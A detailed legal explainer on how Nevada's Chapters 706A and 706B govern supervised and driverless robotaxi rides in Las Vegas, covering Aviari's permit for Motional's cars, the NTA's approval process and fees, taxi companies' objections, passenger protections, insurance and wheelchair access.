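The final text of the Nevada Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 288* (2021) settles part of the dispute. It makes the provider liable for damage as if it were a human driver, so an injured person can pursue a claim against Motional without first showing that the supervisor was the driver. It also requires the provider to carry a minimum amount of insurance whenever it operates the car, with or without a passenger. Watkins had asked for all the companies involved to share liability, but the bill does not require this.

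### Why an empty car falls outside Chapter 706A

The monitor must be physically present "at all times," so if the supervisor gets out and the car drives on, it is no longer a monitored autonomous vehicle. Motional's remote employees can't fill the role from an office. The supervisor must also be aboard while the car drives to the pick-up point, because the service legally begins when the provider accepts a request.

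The statute doesn't specify where in the car the supervisor must sit, so a steward in the passenger seat could count as a monitor under Chapter 706A without counting as a human operator under Chapter 482A. A company could move its supervisors out of the driver's seat and keep charging fares under Chapter 706A if the car qualified to drive without an operator. It needs a different permit only when they leave the car altogether.

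The rest of the arrangement under Chapter 706A depends on having a monitored vehicle. Without one, Motional isn't a monitored autonomous vehicle provider for that trip, and it can't be a "driver" because a driver must be a natural person. A transportation network company's permit allows it to connect passengers only to drivers and to these providers. The permit also exempts the company from the state's general rules for motor carriers, but only for services within the permit's scope. If Uber had sold driverless rides under its ordinary ride-hailing permit, it would have had neither permission nor that exemption.

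The Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 706B* (2026) lets a business connect passengers to fully autonomous vehicles for compensation only if it holds an AVNC permit from the NTA. The chapter does not require a driver, monitor or other employee in the car. According to the Nevada Department of Business and Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026), the approval that Uber's subsidiary Aviari received on 20 August 2026 covers such rides in Clark County.

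### One car that fits both chapters

The chapters overlap, and a supervised Ioniq 5 fits the definitions in both. With an employee aboard, it is a monitored autonomous vehicle, but it is also still a fully autonomous vehicle because that term depends only on the car's design. Read alone, Chapter 706B would have required an AVNC permit for the rides that began in March 2026.

Section 706A.075(3), which Senate Bill 288 added, exempts an AVNC that has received its permit, and any fully autonomous vehicle it operates, from the rules on monitored vehicles. Chapter 706B governs rides in those vehicles even if a supervisor is aboard.

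The subsection doesn't expressly cover a company that has no AVNC permit. The sensible reading is that such a company may operate under Chapter 706A as long as a supervisor stays in the car. Walker told the Assembly committee that the bill separated services with a person aboard from fully autonomous services under Chapter 706B, and that Motional would be a monitored autonomous vehicle provider. Also, if every Level 4 car needed an AVNC permit from the start, the 2021 law would have been useless to the company that had asked for it.

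That is also the main reason to think the March service ran under Chapter 706A. Motional owned the cars, employed the supervisors and received passengers through Uber, which is the arrangement the chapter describes. This is an inference, because the companies' March announcement doesn't mention a chapter or permit. It would be wrong if the business running the cars already held an AVNC permit.

Aviari's approval in August didn't automatically bring every Motional car under Chapter 706B, because section 706A.075(3) applies only to cars that the AVNC operates. If Uber's ride-hailing business was still sending passengers to cars that Motional operated in November, Chapter 706A still applied. If Aviari had received its permit and begun to operate the cars before the supervisors left, the cars had already moved to Chapter 706B by then. Neither chapter defines "operated", so which one covered the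 last months of supervised rides could depend on contracts between the companies.

The overlap lets an AVNC bring its supervisors back without changing permits. Walker predicted that they would return temporarily after a software upgrade, on a new route or when the cars began to drive on faster roads. But a transportation network company can't use its ordinary permit to try a few rides without supervisors.

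### A ride in November and a ride in December

Suppose a passenger took an Ioniq 5 from Resorts World to Downtown in late November 2026 and repeated the trip a week later, after the driverless launch. The table compares the two rides, assuming Uber's ride-hailing business was still arranging the supervised rides.

| | Late November | After 2 December |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | The passenger and a Motional employee behind the wheel | The passenger |
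| Car's category for the paid ride | Monitored autonomous vehicle (inferred) | Fully autonomous vehicle |
| Law on the paid ride | Chapter 706A (inferred) | Chapter 706B |
| Permit holder | Uber's ride-hailing business (inferred) | Aviari |
| Motional's role under that chapter | Monitored autonomous vehicle provider (inferred) | None that the chapter names |
| Why the car may drive under Chapter 482A | A human operator can take control at once | The car can reach a minimal risk condition by itself |

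The passenger would notice little of this apart from the empty driver's seat. Both chapters require, in nearly the same words, that the company offer a fare estimate, take payment electronically and send a receipt.

Motional's own position changed more. Chapter 706A gives the NTA power over providers as well as transportation network companies, so in November the NTA could deal with Motional directly and even bar it from acting as a provider. Chapter 706B gives the NTA power over AVNCs but does not mention a separate business that supplies the cars and the automated driving system. If Motional is only Aviari's supplier, the NTA has to deal with it through Aviari.

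The 2021 rule that makes a provider liable as if it were a driver also stopped applying when the supervisors left. Chapter 706B requires the AVNC to carry insurance but has no matching rule on who is liable. An injured person can still sue under ordinary law, but may then have to show which company's mistake caused the crash, the problem Watkins described.

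## Who holds the permit for paid driverless rides, and how was it granted?

On 20 August 2026, the NTA approved Uber's subsidiary Aviari to sell driverless rides with up to 1,000 cars. Motional's robotaxis almost certainly run under that approval. Motional seems to hold no such permit and probably doesn't need one, because Nevada requires the business that connects passengers with a driverless car to hold it.

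### Why Uber's side needs the permit

In Chapter 706B, the Nevada Legislature defines an autonomous vehicle network company (AVNC) as a business that connects passengers to fully autonomous vehicles "for compensation". It makes no difference who built or owns the car or who wrote its software. The permit allows the company to connect passengers to vehicles through a dispatch centre, an app or other digital means.

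This matters much more for Motional than for Tesla, Waymo or Zoox, because Uber matches Motional's cars with passengers and collects the fares. The other three companies each run their own cars and take their own bookings.

Uber could have applied in the name of its existing ride-hailing business, because section 130 lets the NTA give an AVNC permit to a company it already regulates under Chapter 706A. It may have used a separate subsidiary to keep a problem with the driverless permit, such as a suspension, from affecting the business that dispatches human drivers, but this is a guess.

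The words "for compensation" suggest that a company offering free rides doesn't need an AVNC permit. The NTA's practice has been less clear. In 2025 it gave Zoox a permit that allowed only free rides, but Waymo removed the people from its Las Vegas cars in July 2026, a month before the NTA approved its application. Compensation doesn't have to come from the passenger, so a free service paid for by a hotel or advertiser might still count as a service for compensation.

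### Aviari's application

Aviari applied on 10 July 2026, and the NTA published the notice on 13 July under docket number 26-07015. Objections were due by 13 August. A group of taxi companies objected that day, and the NTA's chairman, Vaughn Hartung, turned them down on 14 August. The three commissioners unanimously approved the application at their meeting on 20 August, along with applications from Tesla and Waymo, according to the Nevada Department of Business and Industry, which contains the NTA.

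The vote did not itself give Aviari a permit. The papers for the meeting, the Nevada Transportation Authority's *Meeting Notice and Agenda* (2026), include an unsigned draft of the order on Aviari. It grants the application but holds back the permit, numbered AVNC 004, until Aviari has met a list of conditions. Aviari had to:

- report any material change in the facts on which the NTA had judged it operationally and financially fit;
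- provide an affidavit for each vehicle, attesting to the inspection that state law requires before a car enters service;
- provide an annual inspection report for each vehicle;
- submit its rates before offering rides to the public;
- provide insurance that meets the requirements of Chapter 706B;
- notify the NTA when the passenger app was finished, so that staff could check it against the law before paid rides began;
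- pay any outstanding fees.

The draft order for Waymo has nearly the same list but no item on insurance. Since applicants are supposed to include a copy of their insurance policy, the extra item on Aviari's list suggests that the company still had to finalize its insurance when the commissioners met.

Most of these conditions concern paperwork. The inspection comes closest to a check on the car, since the statute requires it to ensure that the vehicle functions properly and safely. But the company may inspect the cars itself, so the NTA receives a sworn statement much like the one that goes to the Nevada DMV. Aviari has to provide an affidavit for each car, so the NTA should have one for every Ioniq 5 in the service, whereas the DMV's certificate for regular operation covers a whole make, model and year.

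The department's announcement of 21 August describes some further conditions. The companies must give first responders in their service area a 24-hour emergency contact. They need the NTA's approval to change their operational design domain, geofence or operating parameters. They can't serve Harry Reid International Airport without the county's consent, although the approved area includes the airport.

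#### The 120-day limit

The draft and the announcement differ on the deadline. Under the draft, Aviari had 120 days from the date of the order to meet the conditions, after which the NTA's deputy commissioner could cancel the order and dismiss the application. According to the announcement, the companies had to begin operating within 120 days of receiving their permits.

The difference could matter to a company that finishes its paperwork quickly but isn't ready to carry passengers. Aviari met the deadline either way, because its service began on 2 December, 104 days after the vote. If the NTA issued the order on the day of the vote, the 120 days ended on 18 December. A deadline counted from the permit couldn't have been earlier, because the permit had to come after the order.

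The date of Aviari's permit is less certain. Once staff had verified that Aviari met the conditions, the deputy commissioner could issue the permit without another vote or public meeting. If the driverless rides were lawful from the start, the permit must have been issued between 20 August and 2 December, but the launch date is only indirect evidence that the NTA issued it.

The statute also requires the NTA to issue a permit within 30 days after it has a completed application and has determined that the applicant meets the requirements. The order gives the applicant 120 days to finish qualifying, which is consistent with the statute only if the NTA treats its determination as incomplete until the applicant meets the last condition.

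### Does the permit cover Motional's cars?

Neither the draft order nor the August announcement names Motional or any other car supplier. The link to Motional comes from Uber and the press. After Uber's head of autonomous mobility, Sarfraz Maredia, announced the approval, Engadget's *Nevada allows Uber, Tesla and Waymo to start paid robotaxi service* reported that Uber would operate its 1,000 cars with Zoox and Motional.

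The Nevada Transportation Authority's records support this. Its *2026 Public Notices* (2026) list AVNC applications from Tesla, Waymo and Aviari up to mid-August, but none from Motional. The first four AVNC permits also went to other companies: Zoox (001), Tesla (002), Waymo (003) and Aviari (004). Motional could have applied after mid-August and still received a permit by December, since Aviari's application took only six weeks. But Motional has no app for connecting passengers, so it would have had little reason to pay for a permit to do so.

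It is unclear whether Aviari's permit gives Motional's cars full legal protection. A permit exempts its holder, and each fully autonomous vehicle "operated by such a company", from the state's rules for taxis and other carriers. If Motional operates the Ioniq 5s and Aviari only finds passengers for them, an opponent could argue that the exemption doesn't cover the cars and that Motional is an unlicensed carrier.

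There are good answers to that argument. The definition of an AVNC covers a company that connects passengers to a vehicle, and it doesn't require the company to own the vehicle. One of the NTA's fee rules, in Justia's *Nevada Administrative Code*, refers to vehicles that operate "in affiliation with the company", which is a looser relationship than ownership. If the exemption covered only cars that the network company ran itself, a business that matched passengers with other companies' robotaxis would need an AVNC permit but get little protection from it. Uber's contract with Motional may also make Aviari the operator for legal purposes, but the terms aren't public.

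#### Working with other companies

Under Section 110(4), nothing in Chapter 706B prohibits an AVNC from collaborating on rides with any other person authorized to provide them under Chapter 706, 706A or 706B. This lets Aviari work with Zoox, which has an AVNC permit, or with a licensed taxi company. It also helps explain how one Uber app can offer a driverless car under Aviari's permit and, if the passenger declines, a human driver under Uber's ride-hailing permit.

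Motional fits section 110(4) less clearly because it has no permit of its own, and its only apparent authorization under these chapters is under Chapter 706A, as a provider of cars with a supervisor aboard. But the subsection only rules out one objection to partnerships and doesn't ban those it leaves out. Motional's arrangement can therefore still be lawful, provided that Aviari makes the connection and the cars count as operated under Aviari's permit.

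A 2018 regulation, reproduced by the legal research service Trellis (2018), bars the use of an AVNC's vehicles beyond that company's own authority, even if a broker resells the rides. Zoox's cars would presumably still be bound by Zoox's own permit if they appeared in the Uber app. The rule doesn't restrict Motional in the same way, because Motional has no AVNC permit.

#### Where the permit applies

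Aviari may carry passengers within Clark County, but only "within the Operational Design Domain". The draft order doesn't describe that domain, and Aviari asked the NTA to keep parts of its application confidential. So the public can't see which roads, speeds and hours the NTA has approved, although the Uber app shows where rides are currently offered.

Uber and Motional can add highways when they are ready if the approved domain already includes them; otherwise, they have to go back to the NTA. The draft refers to a single domain, even though an operational design domain belongs to a particular driving system and Uber planned to use at least two systems. The published papers also don't show how the NTA handled that.

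### What an application contains, and what it costs

Section 300 of the NTA's regulations lists what an applicant must submit. According to the version on Justia, a legal publisher's website, the applicant must provide general descriptions of its technology, the qualifications and experience of the people who will run the service, and the service itself, including its fares and rules. It must also submit its company documents, state business licence and insurance policy. The NTA can ask for anything else it needs to fully understand the application.

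The regulation doesn't require crash data, test results or a safety case. An applicant can describe its technology in general terms and leave out confidential information, or include it and ask the NTA to keep it from the public. If something is missing from the application, the NTA has 10 business days to notify the applicant, who then has 15 working days to supply it or risk dismissal.

The fee depends on how many cars the applicant wants to use in its first 12 months.

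| Maximum number of cars | Application fee | Fee per car at the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $6,000 | $60 |
| 500 | $30,000 | $60 |
| 1,000 | $60,000 | $60 |
| 2,500 | $150,000 | $60 |
| 5,000 | $300,000 | $60 |
| 7,000 | $420,000 | $60 |
| More than 7,000 | $500,000 | No maximum |

The fee jumps between bands, so a company that wants 101 cars pays $30,000, or about $297 per car. The fee stops rising above 7,000 cars, so the cost per car falls below $60 once a fleet passes 8,333. Non-profit services for elderly or disabled people pay $200.

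Under this schedule, Aviari's request for 1,000 cars cost $60,000. It opened the Motional service with fewer than two dozen cars, so the fee came to more than $2,500 for each one. A $6,000 application would have covered up to 100 cars, more than four times as many as the launch used, so Uber was evidently paying to be able to add cars and use more than one supplier.

The fee schedule dates from 30 August 2018, and Justia's text is current only to 16 September 2024, so the NTA could have changed the fees since. Recent applications suggest that the bands are the same. Waymo and Aviari each asked for 1,000 cars and Tesla for 5,000, all at the top of a band, and the notices count cars over the first 12 months, as the schedule does. This isn't conclusive, because companies like round numbers anyway. It is also no evidence about the dollar amounts.

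A company also pays an annual assessment based on its gross revenue in Nevada, starting the year after it receives its permit. The NTA may use this money only to recover the cost of administering and enforcing the AVNC rules.

### How Zoox, Waymo and Tesla got their permits

Aviari was the fourth company to receive an AVNC permit number. The table compares the four, with fees calculated from the 2018 schedule.

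| | Zoox | Tesla | Waymo | Aviari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit number | AVNC 001 | AVNC 002 | AVNC 003 | AVNC 004 |
| Notice published | 17 January 2025 | 5 June 2026 | 16 June 2026 | 13 July 2026 |
| Cars requested for the first 12 months | 100 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Interim limit | 65, free rides only | 10, on the Strip | None | None |
| Limit after 20 August 2026 | 100 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
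| Application fee on the 2018 schedule | $6,000 | $300,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |

#### Zoox

Zoox was the first to apply, and its application took the longest. The Nevada Transportation Authority's *Notice of Application* (2025) shows that it asked to run up to 100 vehicles in a specified part of Clark County. While that application was pending, the NTA let the company start on a smaller scale. The NTA's *Order and Permit* (2025), dated 18 June, replaced an earlier Zoox permit with one that allowed up to 65 vehicles and only free rides.

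In July 2026 the NTA raised the limit to 100 vehicles and allowed fares, according to *Tesla asked Las Vegas for 5,000 robotaxi permits* (Gioino, 2026). Zoox started charging on 10 August, when it had about 50 cars on the Strip. It took a year and a half to get from the first notice to paid rides, compared with under five months for Aviari. Zoox also had to wait for its federal exemption, so the NTA wasn't the only cause of the delay.

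#### Waymo

Waymo filed its application on 8 June 2026, and the Nevada Transportation Authority (NTA)'s *Notice of Application* (2026) set a 16 July deadline for objections. The NTA approved up to 1,000 cars with no interim stage. The draft order for Waymo also requires the company to submit its rates and let the NTA review its app before charging for rides.

#### Tesla's 10 cars and 5,000 cars

The Nevada Transportation Authority's *Notice of Application* (2026) shows that Tesla asked for 5,000 cars from the start. On 27 July the Authority (NTA) limited the company to ten cars while it considered that request. Before the August meeting, an NTA spokesperson told Gioino that the ten cars were an interim allowance and that a hearing would decide on the full number. The NTA approved 5,000 cars 24 days after setting the limit.

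Popa (2026), in *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10*, reported that the interim order restricted Tesla to a mapped corridor along the Strip and to roads with speed limits of 45 miles per hour or less. Tesla needed the airport's approval to pick anyone up within a quarter-mile of Harry Reid International Airport. The order also required each car to be marked "Robotaxi" and to have "appropriate human supervision" under SAE standards. Tesla had five working days to report a crash, a system failure or a car stranded on the road.

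On 20 August the commissioners replaced that order with the full approval, after a session that EVwire, an electric vehicle news site, said lasted four hours. Tesla's engineers answered questions at the session, and one of them, Eric Early, said the company would be "extremely happy" to have about 2,500 cars in Nevada within a year, half the number it had requested. Tesla also told the commissioners it was working with law enforcement on a five-minute video showing first responders how to handle its cars in an emergency.

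These answers may have reassured the commissioners, but the statute probably had more influence on the approved fleet size. The NTA must issue a permit to an applicant that meets the requirements, and neither Chapter 706B nor the application rules contain a test for fleet size. The NTA seems to have been cautious with interim permits and then had little basis for refusing the full request.

The day before the vote, Gioino suggested that the NTA had started Tesla at ten because Zoox had a longer record in the city, and that it was using Zoox's gradual expansion as a template. That may explain the interim order, but it doesn't fit the final one, which gave Tesla 50 times Zoox's limit before Tesla had a comparable record in Las Vegas.

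Tesla's approval, like the others, covers Clark County, and changing the approved area requires the NTA's permission in advance. Engadget also repeated a report that Tesla could operate statewide if it notified the NTA, but the official announcement contradicts this.

#### 7,000 cars or 8,000?

The August approvals total 7,000 cars: 5,000 for Tesla and 1,000 each for Waymo and Aviari. TechCrunch's *Tesla, Uber, and Waymo all get the OK* (2026) gives "up to 8,000" for the same three companies. Adding Zoox's 100 cars would bring the total only to 7,100, so they don't explain the difference. TechCrunch may have counted one of the 1,000-car approvals twice. The taxi companies undercounted when they objected to Aviari, listing all three requests but warning of only 6,000 additional cars.

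All of these totals are maximums, and Tesla hopes to run only half as many cars as it is allowed in its first year. According to the official announcement, the limits apply to the first 12 months, but Aviari's draft order caps its fleet at 1,000 cars with no end date. Under the draft's wording, Aviari would need a new decision to exceed 1,000 cars even after the first year.

### The objections

The main opponents were seven taxi companies, including Yellow Cab, Checker and Star, and the firm that manages them. Together they run more than 1,000 taxis in Clark County. They first tried to intervene in Waymo's case, which would have let them take part as a party and present evidence. Hartung refused on 28 July, partly because the rules require an objector to file a protest first and seek to intervene only at a hearing. In Aviari's case, the companies filed a protest and a petition to intervene,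 and Hartung rejected both the next day.

#### Competition

A separate state agency, the Taxicab Authority, limits the number of taxis in Clark County, currently to about 3,530, and regulation also fixes their fares. The taxi companies argued that the limit exists because too many cars worsen service, increase congestion and put unsafe economic pressure on operators. They asked how the state could, if 3,530 is the right number, add thousands of robotaxis that do the same job and whose operators set their own prices. They warned that thousands of employees could lose their jobs.

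Hartung answered that the law left no choice. Section 110(2) forbids the NTA to apply any provision of Chapter 706 to an AVNC operating within its own chapter, and both the taxi limit and the duty to "foster sound economic conditions" come from Chapter 706. Waymo had made the same point in July and added that its business would still be regulated. For example, robotaxis waiting for a booking generally can't park within 50 feet of a taxi stand, and their operators can't solicit passengers on the street. Waymo suggested that the taxi companies take their complaint to the Legislature.

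This reading of the statute is hard to fault, but the NTA never had to decide whether it makes economic sense to cap taxis while leaving entry open to robotaxis. Taxi companies can at least enter the robotaxi market too, since Chapter 706B allows a business regulated under Chapter 706 to apply for an AVNC permit and combine the two services.

The NTA had also changed its approach. When it announced Zoox's application in January 2025, it cited section 706.151 as its authority and invited petitions to intervene. In 2026, it told the taxi companies that it could not apply that section. Its notices for Tesla and Waymo cite Chapter 706B instead and invite only protests. The newer approach follows the statute more closely, but the taxi companies had some reason to expect a hearing.

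#### Safety

The taxi companies also pointed to other operators' problems. Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis after some drove into closed highway construction zones, and several of its cars had got stuck in San Francisco traffic over the Fourth of July weekend. Federal regulators were asking operators about cars that got in the way of emergency crews, and were investigating whether Tesla's system detects when glare or fog blinds its cameras. Las Vegas has plenty of roadworks and large events, so the taxi companies wanted to question Aviari about how its cars would handle them.

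None of these incidents involved Motional's cars, and they are weak evidence about how an Ioniq 5 drives. Hartung made a similar point about Aviari. More importantly, even a relevant record would not have counted, because an operator's past safety performance is not a criterion for an initial AVNC permit. The NTA checks whether the application is complete and the applicant meets the chapter's requirements, while the DMV is responsible for driving technology.

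That answer is legally sound, but it shows the gap that worried the taxi companies. The DMV can't require a driving test and the NTA doesn't consider how well a car has driven, so a company can win approval from both agencies without either one examining its crash record.

#### Secrecy

The taxi companies' strongest complaint was that they had to object to an application they hadn't seen. They requested a copy of Aviari's application, and on 3 August the NTA acknowledged the request and promised a response by 14 August, one day after protests were due. They had received a heavily redacted copy of Waymo's application two days before the deadline in that case.

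Hartung replied that the right to see public records is separate from the permit process, and that the rules don't entitle an objector to a delay while the NTA handles a records request. This may be correct, but it puts objectors in a poor position. Hartung faulted the protest for identifying no defect in the application, but it is difficult to identify one without reading the application. A protest that identifies no defect also doesn't justify a hearing, and without a hearing nobody can intervene to ask for more evidence.

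The Nevada Transportation Authority's papers contain a similar dispute over Tesla. The Livery Operator's Association, a trade group, demanded the company's unredacted application and criticised Tesla for asking that parts of it stay secret "in perpetuity". The NTA refused because Commissioner Louis Csoka had privately compared the redactions with the full text and found each of them justified. The association appealed to the full Authority. Hartung also privately reviewed Waymo's redactions. Outsiders had no chance to test either commissioner's judgements before the vote.

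A Clark County spokesperson complained to Gioino that robotaxis affect the county's fire department, business licensing and airport, although the county doesn't authorize them on its roads.

Kristopher Sanchez, the director of the Department of Business and Industry, responded to the approvals by supporting a review of the rules as the fleets grow, with changes where safety requires them. The NTA could use such a review to release redacted applications before protests are due. But the Legislature would have to change section 110(2) to hold robotaxis to the same limits as taxis.

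## What does the service owe its passengers?

Aviari, rather than Motional, owes most of the legal duties to a passenger in an Ioniq 5, because Aviari holds the AVNC permit and Chapter 706B places those duties on the permit holder. The duties cover the fare, the route, the receipt, the condition of the car, insurance and personal data. The chapter lets the company refer wheelchair users to another provider.

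### From the request to the car door

Suppose a passenger wants to go from Town Square to Resorts World. Town Square is one of the driverless service's pick-up points, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas* (2026). Aviari must disclose its rates and how it calculates fares, either on a website or in the app. It must also offer the passenger a fare estimate before they get in.

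The statute doesn't require the final fare to match the estimate. The NTA's regulations, which the Nevada Legislature publishes as Chapter 706B of the Administrative Code, give passengers firmer protection. A company must file its base rate with the NTA and file any new base rate before using it. It can't charge more or less than the rates in its permit application. An application could presumably describe a formula that raises fares at busy times, as Uber does with human drivers. During a state-defined emergency, the company can't charge more than the base rate on file.

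The rule requires passengers to pay electronically. Taking cash would be hard without a driver, but the requirement excludes people who have no card or other electronic means of payment.

Aviari must give passengers the car's licence plate number before they get in. Uber tells Motional passengers to check the plate and model against the app and then unlock the car from their phone. The plate is the surest way to tell one Ioniq 5 from another, because there is no driver to confirm a name. Passengers have seven minutes to board. The car may wait in a passenger loading zone only for a specific person who has requested it.

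### The decal on the windscreen

Passengers may notice a decal in the lower right-hand corner of the windscreen. The NTA may issue a decal for that car alone, or let Aviari design its own, once it has Aviari's affidavit about the car's inspection and its compliance with the DMV's chapter. Aviari must have the car inspected again at least once a year.

Neither the statute nor the NTA's regulations list what the inspector must examine, so one inspector could disconnect a sensor to see whether the car still stops safely, while another could check only the tyres and lights before signing the form.

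NTA staff may inspect a car while it is carrying passengers or waiting for a request, but only to check its markings and decal. The regulations expressly bar them from using these inspections to judge compliance with Chapter 482A. A decal therefore shows that the company has sworn that the car was inspected, but it doesn't show that a public official has examined the brakes or lidar.

A yearly inspection suits a private car better than a robotaxi. A robotaxi averaging 15 miles an hour throughout Motional's ten-hour day would cover 12,000 miles, roughly a year's driving for a private car, in 80 days. The companies presumably service their cars more than once a year, and Aviari must keep maintenance and repair records, but the law does not require more frequent inspections.

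The regulations also require the car to display the permit holder's name, legible from 50 feet. On a strict reading, that name is "Aviari", which few Uber customers would recognize, but the NTA can approve a symbol or sign instead.

### The route and the receipt

Once the ride begins, Aviari must not deceive the passenger about the destination or take them somewhere they didn't ask to go. It must also avoid a longer route than necessary unless the passenger requests one. The Nevada Legislature defined a longer route as any route other than the one with the lowest fare. That definition works well when the fare is based on time and distance. But if Uber fixes the price before the trip, every route costs the same, so a slow detour may not count as longer.

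The rule also has a wide exception. The NTA can't treat the car's actions as a violation if they are consistent with its operational design domain or technological capabilities. Motional's service doesn't use highways, so the car can take city streets from Town Square even when Interstate 15 would be quicker. The exception also covers a car that stops short of the destination because its system has failed, which is reasonable because the law elsewhere requires that stop. The exception would cover nearly all honest routing decisions, so the rule mainly guards against deliberate cheating.

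Chapter 706B doesn't require a company to have a person available to help passengers during the ride, though Uber offers support through its app. The 24-hour contact that the NTA required in August is for first responders. The statute requires a complaints system, but it need only be available during normal business hours. Motional's cars run until 10 p.m., so under the statutory minimum, a passenger may have to wait until the next day to complain about an evening ride.

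Within a reasonable period after the ride, Aviari must send an electronic receipt showing the starting point and destination, the total time and distance, and an itemised fare. Aviari must also tell passengers how to complain to the NTA, either on a placard in the car or on the receipt.

A complaint may also give the NTA access to records it couldn't otherwise see. Companies must keep records of trips, inspections, complaints and crashes for at least three years, but the statute lets the NTA inspect them "only as necessary" to investigate complaints. The NTA's regulations allow an inspection or audit at any time during office hours, but a regulation can't override a statute, so a company could refuse a general audit when nobody has complained.

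#### Personal data

Aviari may not disclose information that identifies a passenger unless the passenger consents, another law requires it, or the company decides that it must do so to defend its terms of use or investigate a breach of them. The last exception leaves much to the company's judgement. The section doesn't limit what information a company may collect or how long it may keep it.

Motional's part in the service weakens this protection. The section binds AVNCs, and Motional apparently isn't one. If Aviari passes a passenger's name to Motional, it needs consent or another exception, which Uber's terms may provide. But if Motional's own equipment records the passenger, this section doesn't seem to restrict what Motional does with the recording, though other privacy laws or Motional's contract with Uber might.

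### Insurance of $1.5 million per crash

Aviari must have at least $1.5 million of insurance for a crash of the Ioniq 5 during the ride. This amount is the total for deaths, injuries and damage to other people's property, however many people make a claim. If all four passengers in a full car were badly hurt and nobody else had a claim, an equal split would give each $375,000. Aviari can buy the insurance or insure itself under a program that meets the NTA's criteria.

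The requirement applies from the moment the company accepts a request until every passenger has fully left the car, so it covers the empty drive to the pick-up point. It protects people outside the car as well as passengers.

Outside that period, the state requires only the minimum insurance for an ordinary car, which is $50,000 for all injuries in a crash. The $1.5 million requirement therefore applies if the Ioniq 5 hits a pedestrian on its way to collect someone at Town Square, but not if it does so while waiting for a request. Uber and Motional may well carry more than the legal minimum at all times.

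Even the higher amount is well below the $5 million that Nevada requires for testing. The NTA must tell legislators every year whether $1.5 million is enough, based on what companies report paying for crashes in their first 12 months of operation. Serious injury claims often take longer than that to settle, so the figures could miss the largest payments.

### Can a wheelchair user get a ride?

Section 180 covers the passenger at Town Square if they use a power wheelchair and can't move to a car seat. Aviari must let every passenger say that they need a wheelchair-accessible car. If it can't provide one, it must direct the passenger to another accessible provider or means of transport, "if available". Aviari must also adopt a policy against discrimination, including disability discrimination, and it can't charge a passenger extra because of a physical disability.

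#### What Uber and Motional offer

Motional's car almost certainly can't take a passenger who needs to ride in a wheelchair. In May 2026, Uber's page on the Las Vegas service described three seats in the back, one in front, and ample trunk space. Service animals were welcome, but the page didn't mention a ramp or any other way to ride in a wheelchair.

People who can move to a car seat and fold their wheelchair are better off. But since the human supervisors left, they have had to put the chair in the trunk themselves or bring someone who can. Seven minutes may not be long enough to do that alone.

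Zoox, Uber's other driverless partner in Las Vegas, joined the app in November 2026. Its custom-built vehicle can't accommodate wheelchairs either, according to Streetsblog's *Waymo's Nevada rollout violates accessibility law, disability activist claims* (2026).

Uber runs networks of wheelchair-accessible vehicles with human drivers in several large American cities, but its page on Motional rides doesn't offer one in Las Vegas. If Uber has accessible vehicles there, or can arrange them through a partner, Aviari could refer passengers to them within the same app.

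#### The federal rules

The NTA's regulations adopt three parts of the federal disability rules for transport, 49 C.F.R. Parts 27, 37 and 38, as they stood on 2 January 2002. Part 27 bans discrimination in federally funded programs, Part 37 sets out what public and private transport services must do for disabled passengers, and Part 38 contains technical standards for accessible vehicles. An AVNC must comply "if any provision of the regulations applies" to its operation, so the NTA didn't extend the federal rules to companies not already covered by them.

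Part 37 does not require taxi services to buy or lease accessible automobiles. Taxi services may not refuse a disabled person who can use an ordinary taxi, charge that person more, or refuse to help stow a wheelchair. If a robotaxi service counts as a taxi service, Aviari can lawfully run a fleet of only Ioniq 5s. The rule on stowing wheelchairs is harder to meet, because a driverless car has no driver to help.

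#### Brickl's request to the NTA

The approvals of August 2026 soon led to a dispute over wheelchair access. Kelsey Brickl, a disability rights advocate in New York, uses a power wheelchair that weighs 388 pounds and doesn't fold. When she planned a trip to Las Vegas, one company quoted $373 each way between the airport and her hotel on the Strip. Another quoted $254 but could carry only wheelchairs weighing up to 300 pounds, according to *As Waymo expands fleet, some wheelchair users will be left at curb* (Girnus, 2026).

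On 26 August, six days after the vote, Brickl petitioned the NTA to let her join the case, reconsider its approval of Waymo, and pause the rollout until Waymo showed how it would accommodate people like her. She told Streetsblog that she challenged Waymo partly because Uber had a relatively small share of the driverless market. She also told Girnus that Aviari deserved scrutiny and that she had found no evidence that its cars would accommodate complex power wheelchairs.

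The NTA replied through the press that once it has decided a case, someone who isn't a party can challenge the decision only in court. Brickl called the barriers "deliberate and circular" and said her disabilities made emergency litigation in Nevada unrealistic.

Streetsblog argued that Brickl had met a 15-day deadline for seeking a reversal. But notices on other orders in the Nevada Transportation Authority (NTA)'s August papers say that only a party can seek one, and Brickl was not a party. The NTA's position therefore seems correct under that wording. Brickl's complaint that the rules are circular is still partly justified, because objecting in time probably would not have made her a party, as the taxi companies had found in Aviari's case.

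Under the regulations, any interested person can ask the NTA for an advisory opinion on what section 180 requires, although the NTA can decide whether and how to respond. A passenger who receives no referral can also file a complaint about the company.

Waymo said it would comply with Nevada's accessibility requirements and was considering how to go beyond them, but it did not name a provider it would send wheelchair users to. According to Streetsblog, it had no contract with such a provider in Nevada in early September. Teri Williams, an NTA spokesperson, told Girnus that companies have to address accessibility before they receive their final permits, but did not explain what they must show.

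Brickl's request did not stop the rollout. On 14 September, Chen (2026) reported in *Waymo's robotaxis are now available in Las Vegas* that the service had opened around the Strip. The NTA does not appear to have ruled on the request. Under its regulations, a petition counts as denied if the NTA neither decides it nor sets it for further proceedings within 60 days. If the request qualified as a petition, it counted as denied from late October.

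#### A referral without a guaranteed ride

Section 180 only requires companies to refer passengers to an accessible alternative if one is available, although Streetsblog described Nevada law as requiring companies to provide accessible vehicles on request. The section sets no maximum wait or price for the alternative, and it doesn't require a company to have a contract with the provider or check that the vehicle can carry the passenger's wheelchair.

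The ban on extra charges applies to "transportation services", which the chapter defines as rides in fully autonomous vehicles, so it doesn't cover a referral to a van with a human driver. Aviari could apparently satisfy section 180 by directing Brickl to the company that quoted $373. If no accessible vehicle were available at all, section 180 would require nothing more.

One practical reason to allow referrals is that Nevada might have had no robotaxi service if it had required every company to use accessible robotaxis from the start. Waymo told a District of Columbia Council committee in July 2026 that it had not found an electric vehicle that was fully wheelchair-accessible and suited its technology. Streetsblog explained that batteries under the floor get in the way of ramps. A human driver can also help a passenger board and secure the wheelchair, which a driverless car would need new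 equipment to do.

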